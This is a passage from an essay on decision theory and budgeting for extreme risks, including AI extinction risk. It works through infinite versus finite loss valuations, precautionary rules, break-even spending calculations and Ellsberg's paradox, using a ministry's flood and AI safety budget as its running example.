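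2. Evidence about the worst outcomes is limited. When analysts have to estimate how widely outcomes vary from a small number of observations, they should use a probability distribution with fat tails, in which extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly.
3. The amount that society should give up today for one certain extra unit in the future is the average value of that unit across all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
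4. If the tail is fat enough, the value of the extra unit rises faster than the probability falls. The average is then infinite, and society should be willing to pay any amount.

The last step depends on how quickly the probabilities shrink. Suppose the chance that consumption halves *n* times is 1/8ⁿ. An extra unit is then worth 4ⁿ, so the contributions to the average are 4/8, 16/64, 64/512 and so on, which add up to 1. If the chance is 1/3ⁿ instead, the contributions are 4/3, 16/9, 64/27 and keep growing, so their sum is infinite, even though the probabilities of all these disasters add up to only 1/2. In Weitzman's tail, which is fatter still, each further halving eventually becomes almost as likely as the one before, so the sum is infinite even for people who are only slightly averse to risk.

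In Weitzman's analysis, the amount society should spend on the climate becomes finite if consumption cannot fall below some minimum, but it then depends heavily on where the analyst sets that minimum. He took this as a warning that cost-benefit results can depend on assumptions about extreme outcomes that the evidence can't settle. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on the climate.

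William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, as the example with 1/8ⁿ shows. The value of an extra unit of consumption also has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. People with such preferences would pay any amount to remove the smallest chance of losing everything, but real people and governments accept small chances of disaster to save modest amounts. Finally, society has to be unable to learn and change course in time, but governments can still cut emissions further if the climate warms faster than expected. Nordhaus agreed that the choice of probability distribution can matter a great deal.

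An AI catastrophe might meet the last condition better than climate change does, because it could happen too fast for anyone to correct. The evidence is also scarce, which supports the assumption of fat tails. But the condition about preferences has nothing to do with AI, and the theorem fails without it. The dismal theorem gives the ministry a good reason to study the worst outcomes, including those that seem unlikely, but it does not show that their expected loss is infinite.

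### Ranking infinite losses by probability

People who want to keep the infinite loss can try to break the ties. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed that when two actions offer the same infinite prize, a person should choose the one more likely to win it. The proposal is sensible, but it adds a rule to decision theory without explaining where the rule comes from.

In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) measures outcomes against each other instead of giving each its own value. On this approach, one outcome is infinitely valuable relative to another if a person would give up the second for any chance of the first, however small. Bartha then scores each action relative to the best possible outcome. In Pascal's wager, salvation scores 1 and every worldly outcome scores 0. Trying to believe scores *p*, and trying to believe only if a coin lands heads scores *p*/2, so the two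 no longer tie.

The method also works for extinction. Every outcome in which humanity survives scores 1 and extinction scores 0, so an option's score is the probability that humanity survives. An option that leaves a 1-in-100 chance of extinction scores 0.99 and one that leaves a 1-in-1,000,000 chance scores 0.999999, so the ministry can now prefer the safer one.

But flood losses now affect the ministry's choice only when options have exactly the same probability of extinction. A programme that lowered this probability by one in a trillion would rank above a barrier that was certain to save thousands of lives. Bartha also accepts that the calculation assumes a preference for any chance of the infinite prize over any finite prize, and does not try to persuade people who lack that preference. So the method shows that someone can consistently treat survival as infinitely valuable, but gives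 the ministry no reason to do so.

A simpler way to reach the same ranking is to give survival absolute priority. The ministry would compare options first by their probability of extinction, and consider money and other lives only to break ties. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. Colyvan and colleagues sympathise with the sense of duty behind such rules, but object that they rank a tiny chance of a higher-ranked good above the certainty of a lower-ranked one. For example, if saving two species ranks above saving one, a minute chance of saving two would rank above a guarantee of saving one.

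Extinction is a much stronger candidate for absolute priority than the loss of one species, since nobody would be left to recover. The rule would still work badly in the ministry. Almost any spending might slightly change the probability of extinction. A flood barrier, for example, might protect a laboratory that will one day develop a vaccine. Two options would therefore almost never tie exactly on extinction risk, and the whole budget would depend on estimated differences of one in a trillion, which officials have the least reason to trust.

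### A ban on risks of ruin

In 2014 Nassim Taleb and four colleagues proposed a different rule in *The Precautionary Principle*. They argued that cost-benefit analysis works for local harm, which people can survive and learn from, but not for ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through the whole system. They said society should refuse any action that could cause ruin unless its proponents can show that it is safe. They applied the rule to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear power, because they considered nuclear accidents local.

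Their main reason is that small risks add up when people take them repeatedly. If one exposure has a probability *p* of causing ruin, the chance of surviving *n* independent exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 1/10,000, this is about 37% after 10,000 exposures and less than 1% after 50,000. A gambler who goes bankrupt can't make up the loss with later wins. This argument doesn't require the loss to be infinite, and it makes probabilities matter more. But if the chance halves with each exposure, the total chance of ruin stays small, as it did for the endless list of harmful rules that a model might have learned. A government that keeps improving its safety measures can therefore take a risk many times without making ruin almost certain.

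Pamlin and Armstrong make a similar proposal in the Global Challenges report. Safety engineers plot how often accidents kill at least a given number of people, and draw a line to mark which combinations of frequency and death toll are acceptable. The report reproduces a chart on which no probability is acceptable for an accident that kills more than 1,000 people, and suggests drawing such a line for the whole world.

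If the ministry rejects every option that carries some chance of ruin, it must reject them all, including a ban on advanced AI, since a world without advanced AI might fail to stop a pandemic. Taleb and colleagues limit the rule to new actions that could do systemic harm, which helps, but somebody still has to decide how small a chance is too small to count. If that limit is one in a million, a thousand projects that each fall just below it carry a combined risk of nearly one in a thousand. Because a limit accepts some chances of ruin and rejects others, the rule also no longer avoids judgements of probability.

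The philosopher Martin Peterson showed that some precise versions of the precautionary principle conflict with standard requirements of rational choice. Defenders replied that the principle was meant for cases where probabilities are unknown or values can't be compared. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to those cases.

A ban makes most sense for a single decision with a cheap and much safer alternative, such as testing a dangerous system offline instead of connecting it to the internet. It is little help when deciding how to divide €300 million, because no division reduces the chance of ruin to zero.

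### A very large finite loss

The ministry can avoid all these ties by using a finite number. If extinction would kill 8 billion people and each death counts as a loss of $10 million, close to the figures United States agencies use, the total loss is $80 quadrillion. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth $80 billion, and lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 is worth nearly $80 trillion. With a finite loss, the size of a change in probability affects the ministry's choice again, and so does the benefit of flood barriers.

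Nobody could pay $80 quadrillion, which is far more than all the wealth in the world. But agencies derive the value of a life from what people pay for small reductions in risk, not from what someone would pay to avoid certain death. A value of $10 million means a typical person would pay $10 to lower their chance of dying by one in a million, so the $80 billion is $10 for each person on Earth. A country of 10 million people that counted only its own citizens would pay $100 million for the same reduction.

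It is hard to choose a finite value for such a loss. The Global Challenges report cites the American judge Richard Posner, who valued a life at $50,000 and doubled the world's population of 6 billion to allow for future generations, which gives $600 trillion. Pamlin and Armstrong instead assumed that humanity would last another 50 million years, with 6 billion people alive at a time and each living for 100 years, which makes 3 quadrillion people. At $28 million each, a figure that Posner suggested for catastrophic risks, the loss is $84 sextillion, though the report gives $86 sextillion. Pamlin and Armstrong offered this estimate to readers who could not put infinity into their formulas.

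The larger estimate is 140 million times the smaller one, and no evidence about AI would help choose between them. The gap comes from moral judgments, such as how much future people count, and from guesses about how long humanity could last. Discounting, which gives later losses less weight, also makes a large difference. At 1% a year, a loss 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of the same loss today.

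If future people count fully, a finite loss starts to behave like an infinite one. With extinction valued as a loss of $84 sextillion, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it has an expected loss of $84 billion. Hájek similarly argues that in Pascal's wager, a large enough finite prize would make it rational for even the most sceptical person to wager, as long as that person gives God's existence some ordinary positive probability.

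### Domination by tiny probabilities

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) shows that this difficulty is hard to avoid on any theory. It imagines a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 exchanges, she has given up a guaranteed year of life for a less than one in 10²¹ chance of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

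Any theory must treat this story in one of three ways. On a reckless theory, the whole series is an improvement, so a tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than any certain good. On a timid theory, some exchange is not worth making, even though the prize can grow by any amount and the chance hardly falls. On the third kind of theory, each exchange is an improvement, but the series need not leave her better off than she was at the start. Beckstead and Thomas show that the same three options apply to theories about losses.

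Minimising expected loss is reckless when the possible loss has no upper limit. Pamlin and Armstrong quote an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of human life, or 10³² lives of 100 years each. A one-in-10²⁰ chance of losing that future is an expected loss of a trillion lives. On these figures, a ministry that minimised expected loss would let all 8 billion people now alive die to remove that chance, provided the future was otherwise safe. Few people would accept this, and nobody could tell whether the chance was one in 10²⁰ or one in 10³⁰.

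One way to avoid recklessness is to limit how bad any outcome can count as being, which economists call bounded utility. Suppose the ministry scores a disaster that kills *n* billion people as 1 − e⁻ⁿ, where e is about 2.718. The score is close to *n* for small disasters and never exceeds 1. A tiny probability of an enormous loss can't determine how the budget is spent, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of any disaster adds at most one trillionth to the expected score. The limit also rules out infinite expected losses, including Weitzman's.

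Scores differ little between disasters near the limit. A disaster that kills 8 billion people scores 0.9997 and one that kills 4 billion scores 0.982. Saving 4 billion people from the larger disaster therefore lowers the score by only 0.018, about the same as preventing a separate disaster that would kill 18 million. A higher limit confines this problem to larger disasters, but also lets less probable disasters dominate decisions.

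Beckstead and Thomas add that if value is bounded, the importance of helping people here can depend on what happens elsewhere. If a limit applied to all the good in the universe, improving a billion poor people's lives might add almost no value because things had gone well in distant galaxies. To illustrate a limit on badness, they compare two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, heads means a year of suffering for 10¹⁰ people, and tails means one enjoyable day for one person. In the second, heads means a year of suffering for 10⁸⁰ people, and tails means two enjoyable days for one person. If 10¹⁰ people's suffering is already close to the limit, the second gamble is better under the theory, because the chance of one extra enjoyable day outweighs the chance of so many more people suffering.

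Another way is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, but the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. If the threshold is one in a million, a 1-in-100,000 risk of extinction counts, but the rule ignores it if the analyst splits it into 100 scenarios with a probability of 1 in 10 million each. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring the most extreme outcomes until their combined probability reaches the threshold, and using them only to break ties. The repaired rule still gives the threshold too much weight, because a slight change in probability across it can outweigh any difference in the number of lives at stake.

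Assigning a large finite loss suits the ministry best of these approaches, as long as the ministry states whose lives it is counting and does not rely on probabilities too small to estimate. The disputed estimates of an AI catastrophe are not that small. Even the sceptics Lohn describes put the chance at 1 in 1,000, which can be taken seriously without a theory of how to treat one-in-10²⁰ chances. But the ministry's €10 million for AI safety would remove only a small part of the risk. If extinction counts as a loss of $80 quadrillion, the spending would need to lower the chance of extinction by less than one in a billion to break even, and no test or record of past incidents could detect a change that small.

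## How does a budget rank risks that nobody has put numbers on?

The break-even calculation for the ministry's €10 million also works in reverse. Anyone can start with a decision to spend or not and work out what the decision-maker would have to believe for it to make sense.

### From a cost to a probability

Suppose a precaution costs *c* and lowers the probability of a loss *L* from *p* to *p* − *d*. The expected loss falls from *pL* to (*p* − *d*)*L*, so the precaution saves *dL*. It pays for itself when

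*dL* > *c*, or equivalently *d* > *c*/*L*.

The fraction *c*/*L* is the break-even probability. Spending $1 billion to guard against a $10 trillion loss breaks even if it cuts the probability of the loss by 1 in 10,000. If a government decides by comparing costs and benefits, it is treating the cut as larger than that when it buys the precaution and smaller when it declines.

The formula doesn't include the original probability *p*, so two officials who disagree about *p* by a factor of 100 can still agree on the precaution if they agree about *d*. But *d* can't be larger than *p*, because no precaution can remove more risk than there is. Anyone who buys this one on cost-benefit grounds must therefore think the loss had at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening without it. The formula also works only if *L* is finite.

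Because the ministry's budget is fixed, a precaution must save more than anything else the same money could buy. The flood barrier costs €20 million a year and saves €30 million. An AI programme at the same price, aimed at a €1 trillion loss, breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of that loss by 2 in 100,000. To beat the barrier, it must cut the probability by more than 3 in 100,000. If the ministry builds the barrier instead, its choice implies only that the cut is below 3 in 100,000. A cut of 2.5 in 100,000 would save €25 million, which is enough to justify new money for the programme but not to justify taking the barrier's money.

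### The return on the next euro

A budget ranks risks by the return on the next unit of money spent on each, which can produce a very different order from ranking them by size.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a $1 trillion loss and nothing can reduce that probability. The expected loss is $100 billion, but money spent on prevention would be wasted. It may still be worth paying to limit the damage. Now suppose there is a 0.1% chance of the same loss, and spending $10 million would halve that probability. The expected loss is only $1 billion, but the spending reduces it by $500 million, or $50 for every dollar spent.

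Returns usually fall as spending rises. If each further $10 million halves what remains of the smaller risk, the second payment saves $250 million, the third $125 million, and the sixth about $16 million. The seventh would save less than $8 million, which is below its $10 million cost, so spending should stop at $60 million. Doubling the budget at that point would waste money, even though the first payment saved far more than it cost.

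A small budget can therefore mean that the risk is small, that money does little to reduce it, or that a little money has already achieved most of the possible reduction. The ministry spends 20 times as much on floods as on AI safety, but this doesn't show that it considers floods 20 times as dangerous. Concrete for flood defences is expensive, and the ministry may doubt that there are enough good AI safety researchers to hire. At most, the split shows where the ministry expects the next million to do more good.

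### What Americans pay for a year of life

If people divided money this way, the return on the last dollar would be about the same everywhere, because otherwise they could gain by moving a dollar to a better use. Tengs and colleagues (1995) tested something close to this in *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*. They collected published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States, from vaccinations to pollution controls, adjusted them to common definitions, and calculated the net cost of each year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

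These cost figures don't show which measures the country had chosen, so Tengs and her supervisor, John Graham, asked experts what share of the people concerned were getting each of the 185 measures with national data. According to *Dying Too Soon* (Tengs 1997), a report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, the 185 measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures first would have saved about 636,000 more years. Tengs and Graham found no relationship between how cost-effective a measure was and how widely people used it.

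Sickle cell screening for black newborns cost $236 per year of life gained and reached about 80% of them. Emission controls at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per year of life gained and were fully in force. If both were cost-benefit decisions, they would imply that a year of life is worth less than $236 and also more than $5.4 million. Some babies no doubt went unscreened for reasons other than a refusal to pay. But Tengs calculated that moving $45,000 a year from the phosphorus plants to screening would gain 192 years of life.

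Tengs and Graham also put the possible gain at 60,200 lives a year, and Graham called the failure to save them "statistical murder". *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (Heinzerling, 2002) showed that some of this gain was imaginary. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had put into effect only 11 of the 90 environmental measures among the 185. Tengs said that the study had treated just 20 of the 185 measures as wholly unused. It must therefore have counted at least 59 rules that the EPA never put into effect as at least partly in operation, and reallocated money that nobody was spending on them. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, firms might have adopted some of the controls anyway. Heinzerling, a law professor, found it implausible that companies would volunteer for measures costing millions of dollars per year of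 life saved.

Heinzerling also found that several measures appeared more than once, with very different costs. Controlling arsenic at glass plants cost $2.3 million per year of life saved by one estimate and $51 million by another, so some of the spread comes from analysts disagreeing about the same measure. The study left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems, which pollution controls also prevent. It discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years away counted as about an eighth of a year. This greatly reduces the counted benefit of preventing cancer, which tends to strike late in life and long after exposure.

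These objections damage the figure of 60,200 lives and Graham's use of it against environmental regulation, but they do less damage to the finding that spending is inconsistent. Heinzerling herself points out that over half of the possible gain was in medicine and only about 5% in controlling toxic substances. Within medicine, heart transplants cost $158,000 per year of life saved, nearly 700 times as much as sickle cell screening. Analysts had put numbers on all these measures, and the country's spending still didn't follow them. There is little reason to expect spending to be more consistent where nobody has any numbers.

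### Attacks that would have to happen

Terrorism is closer to the AI case, because serious attacks are rare and the worst imaginable ones have never happened. In 2010 a committee of the US National Research Council praised the Department of Homeland Security's methods for analysing natural disasters, but found none of the department's methods adequate for decisions about terrorism. The department had nevertheless been spending heavily on counterterrorism for years.

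Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, worked backwards from that spending. They estimated that by 2009 American governments were spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They left out the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, time lost in airport queues and several other costs. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had already halved the risk, and that the new money removed a further 45% of the original risk. If each successful attack costs *L*, and new measures costing *c* remove a fraction *r* of the risk, the number of attacks a year that would have to be coming is

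*n* = *c*/(*L* × *r*).

For attacks costing $100 million each, this gives $75 billion/($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year. The new measures would have to stop 45% of these, or 750 a year, which is about two a day.

Mueller and Stewart first assumed a loss of $100 million for an attack like the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. They raised this to $500 million after the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, because the manhunt and cancelled travel had cost the city so much. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (2014), they repeated the calculation with the new figure and a slightly more generous 50% reduction in risk. They also applied it to the FBI's $3 billion in counterterrorism spending, assuming that this alone removes 90% of the risk. The table gives the number of attacks that would have to occur without any counterterrorism measures for each budget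 to break even.

| Type of attack | Loss per attack | Extra security spending ($75 billion) | FBI counterterrorism ($3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston bombing | $500 million | 300 a year | 6 or 7 a year |
| London bombings, 2005 | $5 billion | 30 a year | 2 every 3 years |
| 11 September 2001 | $200 billion | 3 every 4 years | 1 every 60 years |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | 1 every 33 years | 1 every 1,500 years |

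Mueller and Stewart compared these rates with the public record. They found 54 cases of Islamist terrorists who planned or committed violence inside the United States in the twelve years after 2001, and these terrorists killed 19 people. They concluded that the $75 billion was not justified, while some readers might find the FBI's budget reasonable. People can use this calculation to judge the two budgets differently without agreeing on the probability of an attack.

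One objection is that there were few attacks because the spending worked. Mueller and Stewart reply that there were also few plots in the months after September 2001, before most of the new measures were in place. They add that a determined terrorist who finds one target guarded can easily pick another. Their reply makes it hard to believe that the spending prevented 300 attacks like the Boston bombing every year, but it doesn't rule out that the spending kept a few large attacks from getting started.

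Another objection is that people fear terrorism more than other dangers, and a study for the Department of Homeland Security proposed counting deaths from it at twice the usual value. But deaths account for about $20 billion of the $200 billion loss in 2001, so doubling their value raises the total by only a tenth.

The nuclear case matters much more. If the yearly chance of a bomb in New York were 1% without the new measures, and they removed 45% of it, that alone would be worth $22.5 billion a year, almost a third of their $75 billion cost. At about 3.3%, it would cover the full cost. Whether the whole budget is worthwhile therefore depends partly on the event with the least evidence, as it would for AI. Mueller and Stewart answer that anyone who finds such an attack likely should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, not on guarding buildings. The average for any large programme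 can hide both good and poor spending. They consider reinforced cockpit doors good value and full-body scanners poor value, for example. They also admit that the value of the next billion dollars is harder to judge than the value of the whole budget.

### How much to spend on AI

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, is the best-known attempt to calculate what the United States should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. It begins with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response, mostly by staying at home, and many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large as the danger from Covid-19 was. Jones concedes that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount.

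In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives after about ten years. The person cares only about their own life, so future generations count for nothing. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies

*s*/(1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*.

Here *δ* is the probability of extinction, *η* is the percentage by which that probability falls when spending rises by 1%, and *v* is the value of the rest of the person's life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is worth $10 million and a year of consumption is $56,000, *v* is about 180. With a 1% risk and *η* = 0.01, which Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

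In the full model's baseline, half of the 1% risk is unavoidable, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best annual spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs. It was zero in 33.1% of runs, generally because the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. If the risk is 0.1%, the figure Lohn reports for sceptics, and the other baseline values are unchanged, the best spending is also zero.

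These percentages fail the break-even test. In the March 2025 version of the paper, Jones values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. The paper seems to mix units, counting ten years of spending towards lowering the risk but only one year's spending as a cost. With all ten years counted, the first dollar in the baseline buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. The same correction lowers the simpler estimate from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%, or roughly $50 billion a year for the United States.

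Actual spending is far below $50 billion. The EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* puts the worldwide total for 2025 at between $700 million and $1.25 billion. AI companies account for $400–700 million of this, philanthropists for $150–250 million, governments for $100–200 million and universities for the rest. The estimate is rough, and outsiders can hardly check the largest part of it, internal company spending. The total also depends on what counts as safety, since some work, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions, makes a product both safer and easier to sell.

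Philanthropic spending has been growing fast. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), the grant adviser Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure. A running total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The funder Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026. Worldwide spending is therefore probably well above its 2025 level, but it would have to grow about fiftyfold to match the corrected estimate for one country.

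Whether this gap is a mistake depends almost entirely on how much the next dollar would reduce the risk. Suppose the United States spends $1 billion a year and raises this by 1% for ten years, at a total cost of $100 million. If *η* is 0.01, the increase cuts a 1% risk of extinction by one in a million. At $10 million for each of 340 million Americans, that reduction is worth $3.4 billion. Under the full model's baseline assumptions, the same spending yields benefits worth only about $40 million, more than 80 times less, although both estimates start from a 1% risk and the same value of life. In the baseline, the first dollars are hardly more effective than later ones. In practice, the cheapest and most useful measures may come first, as Mueller and Stewart assume for security, and then even a low risk could justify some spending.

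Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. They leave out the value of all future generations, because an argument based on it would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive now, and a democratic government could not act on it. Like Jones's, their case depends on the risks being large and the precautions effective, but defending current spending also requires assumptions about both. If the United States turned down another $1 billion of spending on cost-benefit grounds, it would be assuming that the money would reduce the risk of extinction by less than about 1 in 3.4 million.

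### From spending to belief

Nobody in Washington has ever turned down $1 billion on those grounds in a single decision with the alternatives laid out. Congress, several agencies, a few philanthropists and a handful of companies each decide part of the total, and many things besides expected loss affect their decisions.

Companies pay for precautions but would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, which is the most its owners can lose. For them, the $1 billion precaution against a $10 trillion loss breaks even if it cuts the risk by 1 in 500, while for society it breaks even at 1 in 10,000. The owners could therefore decline it even if they believed it would cut the risk by 1 in 1,000, ten times what society would need to justify the cost. Jones considers these uncounted harms "huge" and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to pay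 for safety research.

Funders also react to one another. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* analyses the $34 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for 89 organisations. About 86% went to AI and 7% to biological risks. The fund may consider AI the greater danger, or it may favour AI because governments already pay for pandemic preparation and hardly pay for AI safety. If the second explanation is right, the split reflects a judgement about where the next dollar does most good, and we can learn little from it about how the fund compares the dangers.

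Mueller and Stewart cite the journalist James Fallows, who observed that a politician who backs more security can never be proved wrong. If no attack comes, the politician can say the measures worked, and if one does, that the country needed more of them. A politician who backs less will be blamed for any attack. This pressure raises spending on dangers that voters already fear, but does little for dangers they have not heard of. It also doesn't determine how much a country spends. Britain seemed to face a greater terrorist threat from within than the United States did, but it spent less than half as much on security relative to its size, and its politicians did not appear to suffer for it.

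Legal limits can keep an agency's spending from reflecting what its staff believe. The EPA tried to ban a range of asbestos products, but a federal court overturned the ban in 1991, partly because the judges disagreed with the agency's cost-benefit analysis. Anyone who inferred the EPA's view from the absence of a ban would wrongly conclude that the agency didn't think asbestos was dangerous enough to ban.

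Some budgets follow a formula that cannot be read as a judgement about expected loss. Mueller and Stewart describe a scale on which the Department of Homeland Security gave each possible target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and up to 20 for the likelihood of one. The department then added the two scores instead of multiplying them. A target that scored 80 and 0 would rank above one that scored 40 and 20, even though nobody expected an attack on the first. The resulting grants ranked the targets, but they do not show that any official believed the first had the higher expected loss.

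For these reasons, spending is poor evidence of what people believe. Inferring beliefs from spending is reasonable when a single decision-maker would bear the whole loss, knows the alternatives and wants to minimise expected losses, but budgets are rarely set that way. Whether even that person must have a probability in mind is a separate question.

The break-even formula can test whether a budget is right, whatever the officials who set it believe. Suppose the ministry serves a country of 10 million people and values each life at €10 million, so that extinction counts as a loss of €100 trillion to its own citizens. Its flood defences save €1.50 for each euro spent. Someone proposes moving €1 million from flood defence to AI safety, and the officials refuse because the risk from AI is undefinable. They may have no view about what the million would achieve, and may only be repeating last year's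 split. But if the aim is to minimise expected losses, their refusal is right only if the million would lower the chance of extinction by less than 1.5 in 100 million, and the threshold is lower still if the money would also reduce smaller harms from AI. Calling the risk undefinable gives them no reason to think the reduction would be below that threshold rather than above it.

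## Must a person who chooses have a probability in mind?

The ministry's officials cannot avoid choosing how to use their €300 million, but this alone doesn't commit them to a number, such as the probability that another €1 million for AI safety would prevent a catastrophe. Some people say that choosing does commit them to one, but that claim needs a separate argument. The best-known argument comes from three writers who worked out how to calculate people's probabilities from their preferences.

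### How to get a probability from a preference

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used prices to define a person's probabilities. In a simple example, a ticket pays €1 if it rains tomorrow. You have to name a price, and somebody else decides whether you buy or sell the ticket at that price. De Finetti took that price as your probability of rain. If you name 60 cents for this ticket and 60 cents for one that pays €1 if it stays dry, an opponent can sell you both for €1.20, and you will get back €1 whatever the weather. To avoid a certain loss, your prices have to follow the laws of probability, so these two must add up to €1.

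Money is an imperfect measure because an extra euro matters less to some people than to others. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, had already avoided this problem in 1926 by measuring desires and beliefs together.

1. Find an event that the person considers as likely as not. Suppose she would rather have a holiday than a book. If she doesn't mind whether heads brings the holiday and tails the book, or the reverse, she must think heads and tails equally likely.
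2. Use the coin to measure how much she values other things. Call the holiday 100 and the book 0. If she is indifferent between a bicycle and a coin toss for the holiday or the book, the bicycle is worth 50. Further tosses give a finer scale.
3. Offer her the holiday if the river floods and the book if it doesn't. If she is indifferent between this gamble and something worth 20, then 20 = *p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × 0, so her probability of a flood is 20%.

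In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage developed this idea into a theorem that doesn't start by assuming a coin. If an official would rather win €100 in the event of a pandemic than €100 in the event of a flood, Savage infers that she thinks the pandemic more likely. Her probability can then be measured by comparing the pandemic bet with bets on coin tosses. Suppose she prefers the pandemic bet to the same prize for six heads in a row (a chance of about 1.6%), but prefers the prize for five heads in a row (about 3.1%) to the pandemic bet. Her probability must lie between the two, and longer sequences of tosses will narrow it to a single figure. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet his conditions, or axioms, chooses as if maximising expected value, measured on a personal scale like Ramsey's, using exactly one set of probabilities.

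The most important axiom here is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. De Finetti built it into his method by demanding one price for both buying and selling. Somebody who would buy the rain ticket for at most 30 cents and sell it for at least 60 cents has no such price. Similarly, if the official cannot rank the pandemic bet against any chance between 1% and 3%, comparisons with coin tosses will never narrow her probability beyond that range.

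Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them, and a small bonus can show the difference. Someone indifferent between two bets will take whichever comes with an extra euro, while someone who cannot rank them may still be unable to once the euro is added. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives the example of a person who has weighed the arguments about pausing AI development and cannot say whether a pause would make a catastrophe more or less likely. An open letter calling for a pause has nearly 34,000 signatures, which the person counts as slight evidence in its favour. If the number rises to 40,000, the evidence is slightly stronger, but the person probably still cannot say whether a pause would raise or lower the risk.

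Savage's theorem is a weak argument against someone who says that the risks of AI and floods cannot be compared, because it assumes completeness, which that person denies.

The theorem also requires a prize to be worth the same whatever happens, which fails for extinction. Nobody would pay for a ticket that pays €100 if humanity dies out, however likely they thought extinction was, because nobody would be left to collect. We can't infer people's probabilities from what they pay for precautions alone either, because that also depends on how much they value what they could lose. An official who will pay at most €1 million for a precaution may think that it has a 1 in 100 million chance of preventing a €100 trillion loss, or a 1 in 10 million chance of preventing a €10 trillion loss.

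### Ellsberg's urn

Even people who can rank all their options may have no single probability behind their choices. The American economist Daniel Ellsberg showed this in 1961 with an imaginary urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player draws one ball at random, and its colour determines the prize.

| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
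| Bet 1 | €100 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | €100 | 0 |
| Bet 3 | €100 | 0 | €100 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | €100 | €100 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the probabilities that such a person gives to red, black and yellow. Anyone who wants the better chance of winning €100 and prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must have

*r* > *b*.

Preferring bet 4 to bet 3 requires

*b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, and therefore *b* > *r*.

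No probabilities satisfy both conditions. A dislike of risk cannot explain the choices either. Every bet pays €100 or nothing, so even the most cautious player should want the higher chance of €100.

The pattern can be explained by a preference for known chances. Bet 1 wins with a probability of exactly 1/3, while bet 2 could win with any probability from 0 to 2/3. Bet 4 wins with a probability of exactly 2/3, while bet 3 could win with any probability from 1/3 to 1. These players have violated Savage's sure-thing principle, by which a result that two options share should not affect the choice between them. Bets 3 and 4 are bets 1 and 2 with €100 added for a yellow ball. The players haven't violated completeness, another of Savage's axioms, because they have ranked both pairs.

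Many decision theorists consider the pattern a mistake, like an error in arithmetic. But people usually correct their arithmetic when someone points out the error, and Ellsberg reported that several thoughtful people, including Savage, wanted to keep their choices after considering the axioms.

The ministry's officials may likewise favour flood defence because the chance of a flood is better known than the chance of an AI catastrophe. If so, an analyst would be wrong to treat their budget as evidence that they think an AI catastrophe is improbable.

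### Options without a ranking

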